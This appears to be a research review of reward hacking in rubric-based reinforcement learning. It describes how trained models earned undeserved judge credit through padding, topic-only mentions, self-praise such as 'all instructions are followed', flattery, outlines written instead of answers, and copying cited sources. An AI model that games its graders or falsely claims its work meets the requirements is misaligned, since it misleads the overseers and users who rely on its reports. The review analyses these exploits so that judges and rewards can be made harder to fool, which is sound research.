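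Liu and colleagues found that 7.7% of the judge errors they classified came from mistaking length, tidy organisation or formatting for depth. This figure may understate the problem, because they grouped reports of similar length, so judges saw little difference in length. They also noticed that dense tables and numbers often impressed judges, who overlooked whether the data were correct or traceable. An agent could exploit that weakness without writing a longer report.

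The association between length and score is clearer for other kinds of text. In *MMReview* (2025), model reviewers gave higher scores to longer research manuscripts, while human reviewers often did not. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that model judges also gave higher scores to longer general answers. Neither study controlled for content, so some of the longer texts may have deserved their higher scores.

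### Length in a trained research agent

Shao and colleagues trained the agent DR Tulu with a setup that seems likely to encourage longer reports. To create the initial rubrics, a model is prompted to list what a good answer must contain, including at least five critical elements. The system adds more criteria during training, some of which describe faults. Part of the training also used a citation reward, which can shorten answers.

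The agent's output became shorter at first, then slowly grew longer, and began to shrink again after thousands of steps. Shao and colleagues suggest that the early fall came from unlearning unsuccessful habits from fine-tuning, and that the later one may have come from learning to stay within the limits on output and tool calls. Their measurement includes text returned by the search tools, so it can't show whether the reports themselves became longer or shorter.

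Shao and colleagues' comparison of finished systems is more informative. For one benchmark of scientific questions, the table below combines average answer length with rubric scores from a Gemini model. They don't state the unit of length, but it is probably words.

| System | Answer length | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 6,445 | 91.5 |
| WebThinker-32B, report mode | 4,417 | 91.2 |
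| GPT-5 with search | 2,359 | 92.3 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 2,139 | 89.5 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 2,091 | 88.1 |
| DR Tulu | 1,889 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 1,311 | 83.1 |
| WebExplorer-8B | 1,250 | 78.6 |
| WebThinker-32B, default mode | 92 | 36.7 |

Length clearly helps at the lower end. WebThinker-32B writes very short answers by default and scores 36.7, but in report mode it scores 91.2. Above about 1,900 words, length and score are no longer related, and DR Tulu scores highest with reports less than a third as long as OpenAI's. The systems differ in many other ways, so the table can't show what would happen if one of them wrote more. But it suggests that a report can cover nearly everything a rubric of this kind asks for in about 2,000 words, and that writing more can add little to the score.

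DR Tulu's scores show no sign that reinforcement learning led to padding. On the same benchmark, its rubric score rose from 81.4 to 92.4 after training, and its relevance score rose from 91.0 to 98.8. On a general research benchmark, its readability score rose from 39.5 to 42.4. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, completeness improved but relevance got worse, whereas DR Tulu improved on both. The two results aren't directly comparable because the judges and instructions differed, but they show that coverage can increase without reducing relevance.

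### Separating coverage from padding

A longer report may answer more of the question, so length alone is weak evidence of exploitation. A better test would add different kinds of text to an answer and compare how the score changes. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) tests a metric for conversations this way, extending existing answers with irrelevant text, repeated content or new relevant content. The metric changed little with irrelevant or repeated text and rose much more with new relevant content. Developers could run the same check on a training judge before using its scores as rewards. They would also want irrelevant text to lower the score, so that the agent has a reason to leave it out.

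Testing the trained model requires controlling for length. Researchers could ask the untrained model to write answers as long as the trained model's and grade both with the same judge. If the untrained model met as many criteria, training would have taught the trained model little except to write more. To test whether presence criteria cause reports to grow longer, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one on the original rubrics and one on rubrics that give more weight to correctness and omissions. Mahmoud and colleagues propose similar experiments as a next step.

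The error rate among the added claims is the most useful measure of accuracy. Suppose an early report makes 20 claims, of which 2 are wrong, and a later report keeps them all and adds 30 more, of which 6 are wrong. The overall error rate rises from 10% to 16%, but 20% of the added claims are wrong, twice the original rate. Checkers could compare each added claim with the pages the research agent opened, and separately count the claims that are true but irrelevant to the question.

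## How do reports earn credit for criteria they do not meet?

A judge may credit a criterion because the text raises the right subject, even though it leaves out what the criterion asks for. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asked how often to have check-ups after getting a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion required the answer to ask where the patient lived. The answer gave no schedule and only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

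Fan and Yoon then tested how much this kind of credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers for which Qwen3-8B had earned credit during training, when it was answering health questions without searching. GPT-5.5 deleted everything that met a given criterion and left the general statements around it. After the deletion, GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited in the full answers, and GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general statements and left the required content, the two judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of their credits. Removing the required content therefore lowered the share of credits kept by only 11 and 25 percentage points more than removing general statements did.

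GPT-5.5 may not have deleted all of the required content, which would make the judges look worse than they are. Some answers may never have contained that content, but then the judges were wrong to give them credit originally.

### The mistakes behind the false credits

Mahmoud and colleagues classified false credits on a much larger scale. From their four main runs, they collected the 53,447 credits that their exploitation rate counts as false. GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations, then described the training judge's logical mistake in one sentence, without mentioning the subject matter. A smaller model sorted these sentences into six types, which form three groups:

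| Group | Type of mistake | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Partial fulfilment (36.0%) | Missing conjunct: the judge accepts one required part and overlooks another | 32.9% |
| | Incomplete list: the judge accepts fewer items than required | 3.1% |
| Implied content treated as stated (34.6%) | Inferred claim: the judge fills in a claim the answer never makes | 17.9% |
| | Missing support: the claim is there, but not its required reason, contrast or qualification | 16.6% |
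| Imprecise matching (29.4%) | Topic-only match: the answer covers the right subject without the required claim | 21.1% |
| | Related concept: the judge accepts a similar idea as the required one | 8.3% |

These invented examples show how each group might look in a report on congestion charges:

- **Partial fulfilment:** The criterion asks how much pollution fell and over what period. The report contains the sentence "Nitrogen dioxide fell by 12%" but gives no period.
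- **Implied content:** The criterion asks the report to state that drivers switched to buses. The report contains the sentence "Bus ridership rose after the charge began", and the judge assumes that the new passengers used to drive.
- **Imprecise matching:** The criterion asks the report to state that pollution rose just outside the charging zone. The report contains the sentence "Air quality near the zone's boundary is an important concern."

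In almost a third of the cases, the training judges passed a criterion even though the answer met only part of it. Mahmoud and colleagues had told the judges to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part, except in lists introduced by words such as "including", where one example was enough. The panel had the same instructions and rejected these answers, so the instruction alone wasn't enough to make the training judges check every part.

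Topic-only matches make up about a fifth, or roughly 11,300 cases. They are an especially easy way to earn credit because they require no knowledge of the answer. A report can say that it is important whether pollution rose outside the zone without saying whether it did. By contrast, a report usually has to get something right to earn credit for half of a compound criterion.

The percentages are shares of all mistakes, so they don't show how often a judge misgrades each kind of criterion. Missing conjuncts could be common simply because the rubrics contain many compound criteria. Models also did all the labelling, working from the judges' explanations, which may not reveal what led to a verdict.

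### Why a stable mix matters

The proportions barely changed during training. They were also nearly the same in medicine and science and under both training judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these mistakes probably reflect general limits of grading with rubrics rather than weaknesses specific to one model.

If that is right, a developer can sample false credits early in a run and expect the same kinds later, in larger numbers. Watching for new kinds of mistakes would not reveal the increase, because the mix can stay the same as the number rises. A stronger judge should make fewer mistakes, but the developer would still need to look for the same kinds.

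The stable mix doesn't show that the policy learned to produce these particular half-answers. The answers also grew longer, and a judge with fixed weaknesses would make more mistakes on longer answers, in roughly the same proportions, even if the policy had learned only to write more. The percentages could also stay the same while the policy's writing changed, because an empty heading and a vague sentence might both count as topic-only matches.

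### Criteria that a mention can satisfy

Sometimes the judge is right to give credit, but the criterion is too weak. If a criterion only asks a report to discuss pollution outside the charging zone, the invented sentence about air quality near the boundary arguably meets it.

Shao and colleagues distinguish descriptive criteria, which only ask for a topic ("The response should discuss benchmarks"), from assertive criteria, which state a specific fact, such as the names of the benchmarks. They warn that a model can score well on descriptive criteria by mentioning a point superficially, or even by inventing facts.

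The paper on the research agent DR Tulu compares rubrics that a model wrote from memory with rubrics that a model wrote after a web search. Only 22% of the criteria written from memory were specific, compared with 56% of those written after a search and 52% of those the system added during training. A likely reason is that a model can't write a criterion that requires a particular finding unless it knows the finding exists. A version of GPT-4o with web search classified the criteria, and its instructions were to count those about style and structure as non-specific too, so a passing mention would not satisfy every criterion in the remaining 78% and 44%.

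Shao and colleagues also trained the agent for 500 steps on each kind of rubric, without adding criteria during training. Its average score across four benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 56.7 with the search-based rubrics and to 55.6 with the ones written from memory. The difference between the two is small, and the rubrics written from memory gave slightly better results on one benchmark. The two sets also differed in what they required, so the comparison can't show how much specificity itself helped. It also doesn't show whether the agent's reports earned false credit.

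Specific criteria only help if the judge enforces them. In the rubrics used by Mahmoud and colleagues, criteria that a report can meet just by covering a topic carried only 3.3% of the weight, while criteria that require a particular assertion carried 49.4%. Yet a fifth of the false credits were given for covering the topic alone. That credit would have been correct under a topic-only criterion, so the judge must have given it on criteria that required more.

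More detailed criteria can also give a judge more requirements to overlook. Shao and colleagues' instructions for writing DR Tulu's initial rubrics call for several precise requirements in each criterion. Suppose a report meets only one part of a three-part criterion with a weight of 3. A judge that wrongly passes the whole criterion awards 3 points. DR Tulu's judge can give half marks, which would reduce the award to 1.5. If each part were a separate criterion with a weight of 1, the report would earn 1 point if graded correctly. Splitting criteria requires more verdicts, but it gives the judge fewer chances to overlook a missing part.

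### Matching words or matching topics?

A topic-only match can contain none of the criterion's keywords, and a sentence can contain all of them without saying anything relevant. If a judge responds to the words themselves, a policy can earn credit just by repeating them. Some researchers have planted a preference for particular words in a judge, and some evidence suggests that judges can also have such preferences without anyone planting them.

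The clearest case involves a document-review system, not a report-writing research agent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on systems that review contracts and other documents, describes one that flagged clauses that broke a policy and explained why. A judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's, and a second model, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrote the system's instructions to raise its scores, without using reinforcement learning. The optimiser eventually made the system begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of the judge's favoured vocabulary. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

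Wahi also describes the opposite mistake, in which the judge failed the system's explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. The system and a human reviewer had agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement, and their reasons were different but compatible. Together, the two cases suggest that a judge can pass a weak explanation or fail a good one because of its wording.

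The rise from 23.1% to 80.0% is imprecise because each set of documents with graded explanations contained at most 19 cases. With so few cases, 23.1% must be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% is not possible with 13 cases, so the two figures probably come from different numbers of cases. Precision did not change, so the system got no better at finding defects, but its new explanations could still have been somewhat closer to the reviewers' reasoning. Grading the preamble with the actual reasons removed would show how much credit the vocabulary earned by itself.

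In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in a small model that did not search. They first fine-tuned it on science answers that a larger model had written with the rubric in view, then trained it by reinforcement learning on a judge's rubric scores. The model increasingly wrote that its answers met the requirements instead of meeting them. One physics task required it to derive a combinatorial count, a partition function and a final distribution. Its answer only announced them, yet received full marks.

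By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the answers for referring to the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length. Wang, Shi and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers and told it not to give credit for such claims alone, and the policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Naming the required content had evidently often earned credit. But the answers also included claims that this content had been provided, so the judge may have accepted those claims rather than matched the words.

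A very short text can earn full credit when a judge checks each requirement separately. In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write synthetic abstracts of biology papers. Each request specified eight attributes, such as the organism and the type of experiment. Another model identified the attributes of the finished abstract, and the reward was the share that matched the request. During reinforcement learning, the small model began writing very short summaries, and its text became much less similar to real abstracts, which averaged around 300 tokens in that collection. One single-sentence summary about memory in fruit flies scored 8 out of 8.

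The phrase "We experimentally evaluated" was enough to earn credit for work done in a laboratory. Mentioning fruit flies earned credit both for the organism and for a sample made up of cell or animal replicates, although the sentence didn't describe the sample and the judge seems to have inferred it. Most of the other credits are reasonable, so the larger problem was that the reward didn't require a full abstract. The model's behaviour shows that exploiting a rubric can make text shorter as well as longer, depending on what the rubric leaves out. Research agents may not do the same, since this model wrote short synthetic texts and did no research.

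Loose topical matching is much better documented than literal keyword matching. Mahmoud and colleagues found thousands of topic-only matches, under two judges and in two subjects, though always in a model that answered without searching. The evidence for keyword matching is mainly Wahi's two cases, plus the physics answers, which have another plausible explanation. None of these studies measured either behaviour in a trained research agent.

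Researchers could edit finished research reports to test whether a given judge is crediting a criterion's words or its topic. In one copy of a report, they could replace a required claim with a sentence that uses the criterion's words but asserts nothing relevant. In another copy, they could replace it with a sentence that stays on topic but avoids those words. If only the first copy kept its credit, the judge would be responding to the words.

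## Do trained models learn a confident or self-praising tone?

Several teams have seen models trained on rubric scores praise their own answers. There is much less evidence on whether this training makes them sound more certain than they should.

A report on congestion charges overclaims if it turns "one small study suggests that pollution fell" into "pollution fell", because the new wording expresses more certainty than the evidence allows. "This report covers every aspect of the question" is self-praise, which gives the judge a verdict on the report instead of content. "What an insightful question" is flattery of the reader. Researchers often call flattery sycophancy, but they also use that word for agreeing with a user's false claim and for withholding corrective feedback, as *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) points out.

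A search for stock phrases can find much of the self-praise and flattery in a model's output. Overclaiming is harder to detect, because a statement like "pollution fell" is an overclaim only if the evidence for it is weak.

### Self-praise in training runs

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, such as listing hikes in a given order and format. The model earned a reward only if the judge passed it on every criterion in the rubric. In early experiments, it began adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving undeserved rewards. A response that meets nine criteria out of ten earns nothing, so adding a sentence that persuades the judge to pass the tenth earns the full reward.

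He and colleagues responded by fine-tuning the judge on human experts' verdicts, which raised its agreement with experts from 0.515 to 0.728, out of a maximum of 1. They also added two criteria to every rubric, one against oddities such as verbose self-evaluation and one against answers that break off mid-sentence. They report that these changes solved the problem and that it came back when they left out the extra criteria. But they give examples rather than counts, so it's unclear how common the self-praise was or how much each change helped.

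The only count of confident or self-praising language comes from Wang, Shi and colleagues. A keyword search flagged it in 75.2% of the answers from their science run and 1.7% of those from a comparison run with the same training judge. The runs differed in how the small model was prepared before reinforcement learning. In the science run, it learned to reproduce complete answers by a larger model that had the rubric and instructions to maximise its score. In the comparison run, the small model wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each next token towards those of a larger model that had the rubric.

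Regrading the flagged answers halved the first run's score but barely changed the comparison run's, which fell from 0.894 to 0.889. So training with a judge that accepts self-praise doesn't always produce a policy that praises itself. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy already writes at least occasionally. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the small model copied claims of compliance from the larger model's answers, and that the judge then rewarded them.

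Their physics example shows how strong the incentive can be. The model that only announced a derivation got full marks, while the comparison model wrote out formulas for the same task and got 0.648. If both answers had been in one GRPO group, training would have reinforced the one without the derivation. The model that wrote it also claimed that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, which is almost certainly false because the judge could process only 8,192 tokens in total.

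By step 600 of the first run, all eight answers had full marks in 41.2% of the groups. The rubric scores within each of those groups were identical, so they provided no training signal to move the policy back toward real derivations.

Wang, Shi and colleagues also did a run without telling the larger model to maximise its score. The policy first trained on those answers learned a different trick, writing instructions for an answer instead of the answer itself. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance, and got full marks. By step 896, a filter for such outlines flagged 42.6% of the answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The filter can also catch legitimate advice, but the lower score suggests that much of the credit was undeserved.

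### Flattery in training runs

The evidence on flattery comes from Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model first to follow instructions and then to handle creative and emotional conversations, without searching. In early runs, the training score rose sharply without any real improvement. They inspected responses with unusually high scores and used the patterns they found to build a filter. It gives a score of zero to any response that praises the user's question in the first sentence or praises itself anywhere in the text.

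The filter defines flattery narrowly. It counts "This is a great question" but not "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field", because the latter praises the subject rather than the question. It would also miss flattery in a response's second sentence. Huang and colleagues report that the filter prevented the sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer.

They don't say how often the model flattered users, or whether it did so less before training. Chat models may open with a compliment anyway, so compliments in high-scoring responses don't show that flattery raised the scores. Some of the rubrics could plausibly have rewarded it, though. One rewarded responses for making a genuine and empathetic connection with the user, and a judge could mistake a compliment for warmth. Rubrics for research reports seldom reward warmth, so flattery probably does less to raise a research agent's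 score.

None of these models was a research agent. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted biases in judges to study how policies exploit them, so their results don't show how common those biases are in ordinary judges.

### Do judges prefer confident wording?

To answer this, researchers have to change how certain a text sounds without changing its content. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test that used 2,000 answers to factual questions, each in three versions: a plain one, an emphatic one with a phrase such as "I am confident that", and a hedged one with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". The judges saw the reference answer and only had to decide whether each version was correct.

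For answers originally written by GPT-4, this table shows the percentage that two of the judges accepted:

| Wording | Llama-3-8B, correct answers | Llama-3-8B, wrong answers | Llama-3-70B, correct answers | Llama-3-70B, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.0 | 53.2 | 94.8 | 32.1 |
| Emphatic | 90.1 | 38.4 | 94.4 | 26.3 |
| Hedged | 47.8 | 12.8 | 91.8 | 23.8 |

The model judges penalized hedging the most, but emphasis didn't help either. A policy trained on the smaller judge's verdicts would gain by dropping hedges and lose a little by adding "I am certain". Its answers would become flat assertions, and a search for boastful or emphatic phrases would miss the change. Human judges based their verdicts on whether the answer was correct, so the model judges' penalty for hedging didn't simply reflect a standard they shared with people.

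The larger judge was much less sensitive, and both judges are old models. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) later found a clear preference for confident wording in all seven models it tested, though in a very different setting. The models graded answers to job interview questions on a five-point rubric. Each answer had a confident version and a hedged version with the same content. The confident versions averaged 3.276 and the hedged ones 2.610.

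This gap of two-thirds of a point may not carry over to research reports. Interviewers often interpret hedging as a lack of confidence, but Kharchenko and colleagues note that it is useful in scientific writing. A judge told to grade a research report might treat "the evidence suggests" as a strength.

A judge's setup also affects how much it favours an assertive tone. *Faithful or Fabricated?*, a 2026 test of judges' verdicts and explanations, made one of two candidate answers more assertive. This shifted the probability of a verdict for that answer by 4 to 11 percentage points under the standard judging procedure, 8 to 14 points under a second procedure, and 0 to 2 points under a third. Under the standard procedure, only about 35% to 65% of all the movement in the verdicts was towards the more assertive answer, so some of it may have been general instability.

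Newer judges aren't necessarily less biased overall. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) compares judges on twelve tests, including tests of answer order and emotional tone. The median 2026 language model changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for the older GPT-4o. These figures average many kinds of bias, so they don't show how judges respond to hedging.

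GRPO compares reports within a group, so a judge's preference for confident wording affects training only if those reports differ in how much they hedge. The rubric can also favor confident wording, even if the judge is unbiased. If a criterion requires a report to state that pollution fell, a strict judge could reject "pollution may have fallen", even when the cautious wording is more accurate.

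Rubrics can also encourage superficial caution. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that stock disclaimers can earn credit for safety advice. A model could therefore learn to recommend seeing a doctor while stating its medical claims with too much certainty, and counting cautious phrases would make it look more careful.

### Overconfidence in finished research agents

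*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, August 2025) audited public search systems and research agents on 168 debate questions. Many of the questions favoured one side, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. A model judge rated from 1 to 5 how confident each answer sounded. On 100 answers, its ratings correlated at 0.72 with those of two human annotators.

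The audit counts an answer as overconfident if it gives only one side of the debate and has the top confidence rating, 5. The last column below divides the overconfident share by the one-sided share, which gives the fraction of one-sided answers that had the top rating.

| Research mode | One-sided | Overconfident | Top confidence among one-sided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouChat | 63.1% | 19.6% | 31% |
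| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 15.2% | 28% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 11.2% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 5.6% | 9% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0% |

Most one-sided answers therefore did not use the most confident tone. The research modes also compared well with ordinary search. Perplexity's search mode gave one-sided answers to over 83% of the debate questions and sounded very confident in more than 90% of its answers. GPT-5 differed little between modes: 16.4% of its answers were overconfident in search mode and 15.2% in research mode.

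These figures don't measure overclaiming directly. An answer counts as overconfident when it is one-sided and firm in tone, so the measure includes answers whose evidence is also one-sided and misses balanced answers that overstate every finding they cite. The low figure for Perplexity's research mode is especially hard to interpret, because the same audit found that 97.5% of the mode's relevant statements were unsupported by the sources it listed.

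An audit of a finished product cannot show that training on a judge's scores caused its tone. The tone could also come from the original model, fine-tuning on example reports, the company's hidden instructions or the pages the agent found. OpenAI has said that it used a model grader to train its research agent, but to isolate the effect of that training, researchers would need reports from the same agent before and after the training.

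### Measuring the effect of training

No study found for this report measures how certain a research agent's wording is before and after training on a judge's scores. Existing quality ratings are hard to use as a substitute. For example, the correctness scale in *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a paper on rubric-based training, counts overconfidence as an error along with fabrication and wrong numbers, so a lower rating wouldn't show which of them had increased.

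A direct test would save copies of the agent before, during and after reinforcement learning and give them all the same questions and the same fixed set of sources. One group of raters would score how certain each claim sounds, from 1 to 5, without seeing the sources. Another group would score how strongly the sources support the claim, also from 1 to 5, after someone had removed the hedges so that the wording couldn't influence them. Then, for each claim:

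overclaiming = certainty of the wording − strength of the support

Suppose the sources contain one small study in which pollution fell, and the raters give that evidence a 2 for support. Before training, the agent writes that pollution "may have fallen", which gets a 2 for firmness, so its overclaiming is 0. After training, it writes that pollution "fell", which gets a 5, so its overclaiming rises to 3. Keeping the sources fixed matters because a trained agent that could search freely might find several strong studies, which might raise the support to 5 and justify the firmer wording.

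People should rate how well the evidence supports at least a sample of the claims, because model judges are poor at noticing problems with evidence. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) planted faults in research agents' reports and had judges score each report with and without the fault. The best judge scored the original higher in only 47.5% of cases, with ties counted as failures.

If overclaiming rose, a second training run could test whether the judge's response to wording was the cause. Another model would rewrite each report so that every claim sounded equally certain, and the judge would score only the rewritten version, so the agent could not raise its score by dropping hedges. If the agent dropped hedges in the first run but kept them in the second, the judge's preference for confident wording would be the likely cause.

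## What happens when citations and source support are rewarded?

A judge can check a research agent's claims against its sources, so some developers add a reward for citations, or for claims that the sources support. This reward should discourage made-up claims, but an agent may be able to raise it without making the report more reliable.

An agent writing a report on congestion charges could go wrong in five ways. It could attach four studies to the undisputed statement that cars emit nitrogen dioxide, which is citation padding. It could cite a real study of traffic speeds for a claim about air pollution that the study doesn't support. It could cite a study that doesn't exist. It could copy sentences word for word from its sources, which makes a checker very likely to find them supported. If its reward counts searches, it could also run searches and never use the results.

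Checking that a cited source exists catches only the invented study. Checking that the source supports the claim also catches the traffic study, but it favours text copied from the source. Neither check shows whether the reader needed the citation.

### DR Tulu's citation reward, step by step

Shao and colleagues gave the research agent DR Tulu a citation reward alongside its rubric score. In its reports, each citation marks a claim and gives the ID of a text snippet that the agent's tools returned. The reward is calculated as follows:

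1. **Claims:** The scoring software extracts the report's claims and the snippet IDs attached to each.
2. **Recall:** If a claim has citations, the judge reads all of its cited snippets together. It gives 1 if they fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. If a claim has no citation, it gets 0 if the judge thinks it needs one and 1 otherwise.
3. **Precision:** A claim gets 1 if its cited snippets, again taken together, are relevant to it, and 0 if they aren't. A claim without citations gets 1.
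4. **F1:** For each claim, F1 is 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision), or 0 if both are 0. The software then averages F1 over all claims.
5. **Format share:** This is the fraction of the different IDs in the report that belong to snippets the agent really retrieved. A report with no citations gets 0.

citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × format share

Suppose a report on congestion charges makes four claims:

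| Claim | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution fell by 12% (the cited study fully supports this) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The fall lasted five years (the cited study covers three) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Hospital admissions for asthma fell (the cited study is about asthma but has no data on admissions) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Many large cities have heavy traffic (no citation, and none needed) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

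The average F1 is 0.67. All three IDs are real, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4, or 0.80. If the agent had invented the ID for the asthma claim, the format share would be 2/3 and the reward would fall to 0.67.

### Which faults can this reward pay for?

The formula treats the five faults very differently:

| Fault | Effect on the citation reward |
|---|---|
| Needless citations | Usually none, because the judge reads a claim's snippets together |
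| A source that doesn't support the claim | Recall falls to 0, but the ID still counts towards the format share |
| An invented reference | The claim gets no support, and the format share falls |
| Copied text | Full marks, if the agent cites the snippet it copied |
| Searches made for show | None, though a separate reward pays for searching |

A weak citation can therefore earn more reward than no citation. If every claim in a report needs a source and none has one, the reward is 0. If the agent attaches a real but unhelpful snippet to every claim, it gets 0.4 for the format share alone. The agent can also reduce the penalty for an invented ID by adding real ones. If one of three IDs is invented, the format share is 0.67, but adding seven real IDs raises it to 0.90.

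Adding bland statements would also raise the average reward, since the claim about heavy traffic earned a full F1 without any evidence. But because the reward is an average rather than a total, a report whose citations are already sound gains nothing by adding more citations.

These weaknesses follow from the formula and don't show that DR Tulu exploited them. The rubric score may also have offset the gain from exploiting some of them. The only exploit of citation scoring that Shao and colleagues name is copying retrieved text verbatim to maximise citation precision. They give it as an example of reward hacking that rubric criteria added during training can penalise. They don't report a rate of copying, so it's unclear how often the agent copied or how much the added criteria reduced it.

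To test the effect of the citation reward, they split a training run in two at step 650 and continued both branches to step 1,300, one with the reward and one without it. The average score over four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. The branch without the reward scored slightly higher on three benchmarks and slightly lower on the fourth.

This is good evidence that the citation reward wasn't causing the overall gains at that stage. It is weaker evidence about the reward's effect on citations, because both branches had already trained with it for 650 steps. Also, only one of the four benchmark scores includes citation quality, and the comparison doesn't report citation quality separately.

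In the main run, Shao and colleagues also switched the reward off after step 650 because it had levelled off and slowed training. They switched it back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000 because citation performance had dropped. Citation quality may therefore decline over a few thousand steps without the reward, even if it holds up for the first few hundred, although they don't say how large the drop was.

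### Why copying raises a support score

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured how rewarding source support affects copying. Their models did not search. Each model received a question with one to five passages and had to answer in its own words, using only those passages and no citation markers. The experiment therefore tests a reward for support, not for citations.

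A small checking model estimated the probability that the passages supported each sentence, and a sentence counted as supported if that probability was at least 0.5. The reward, R, was the share of supported sentences. A sentence counted as copied if at least half of its words lay in runs of five or more words that also appeared in the passages.

Let ρ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied. Let s_c be the share of those copied sentences that the checker supports, and s_a the share it supports among the sentences the model wrote itself. The copied sentences contribute ρ × s_c to the reward, and the others contribute (1 − ρ) × s_a. Adding the two gives:

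R = ρs_c + (1 − ρ)s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

Suppose the checker marks as supported 80% of the sentences the model writes itself and 95% of those it copies. If a fifth of the sentences are copied, the reward R is 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.83. If four fifths are copied, R is 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 0.92. The extra copying raises the reward by 0.09, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

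This works only if copied sentences are supported more often than the models' own, so Pham and colleagues checked that first. They took four models that had not yet been through this reinforcement learning and sampled eight answers per question on four collections of questions. For every model and collection, the models' own sentences were unsupported 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as the copied ones. Results from two other checkers showed nearly the same pattern, as did an existing set of human-labelled answers, in which 12.2% of the sentences written by models contained errors, compared with 1.9% of the copied ones.

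The human labels show that copied sentences really are better supported, so the checker isn't scoring them highly just because their wording is familiar. Even a perfect checker would reward copying, because the formula doesn't account for whether the model wrote the sentence. A stronger judge can't fix that, just as it can't fix a rubric with a missing criterion.

### Penalties that moved the problem

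Pham and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on this reward. The table summarizes its answers to ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers. An "empty" sentence is one the checker would accept based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column gives the share of known short answers that appeared in the text. All figures except the word counts are percentages.

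| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Known answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

Plain GRPO nearly doubled the copy share and cut the answers to less than a fifth of their original length. By the end of training, 81% of the answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. The answers also lost much of what had been asked for, which makes the copying harder to defend as a way of answering the question with accurate quotations.

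A KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy drifts from the original model, kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and empty sentences became more common. The copy penalty subtracts a small amount in proportion to the copy share, enough to cancel the average advantage of copying. It reduced copying, but the model then declined most questions. Saying that the passages don't contain the answer requires little copying, and the checker must have accepted most of these refusals, because the reward stayed at 92.0. Across all models and question sets, 47.2% of the refusals under the copy penalty were for questions that the passages at least partly answered.

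An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with plain GRPO raised the same reward differently, by writing vague sentences such as "A film was made." The reward reached 99.8%, while the share of known answers the model included fell from 35.2% to 0.5%. Monitoring only for copying would have missed this failure, because the model's copy share fell to 4.6%.

### Credit for individual sentences

Part of the problem is that GRPO applies one advantage to a whole answer. Pham and colleagues calculated that, in the untrained models' answers, GRPO would reinforce 72.0% of the copied sentences and 75.5% of the supported sentences the models had written themselves, excluding answers that exactly matched their group's average. That difference is too small to steer a model away from copying.

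Their alternative, called Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately. A sentence gets no credit if it is copied, if the checker accepts it from the question alone, or if the passages don't support it. Otherwise its credit depends on p, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

credit = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5

The credit is 0 at p = 0.5, about 0.58 at 0.75, 0.85 at 0.9 and 1 at certainty. The method then compares each sentence with every sentence in all eight answers to the same question, instead of comparing whole answers.

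Suppose a group contains only four sentences: a copied one, an empty one, and two original ones with p = 0.75 and p = 0.9. Their credits are 0, 0, 0.58 and 0.85, and their advantages are −0.97, −0.97, +0.61 and +1.32. Training makes the copied and empty sentences less likely, even if they appear in an otherwise excellent answer. An accurate quotation gets the same negative advantage as a false statement, so the method suits summaries better than work that depends on exact wording, such as a report on a statute.

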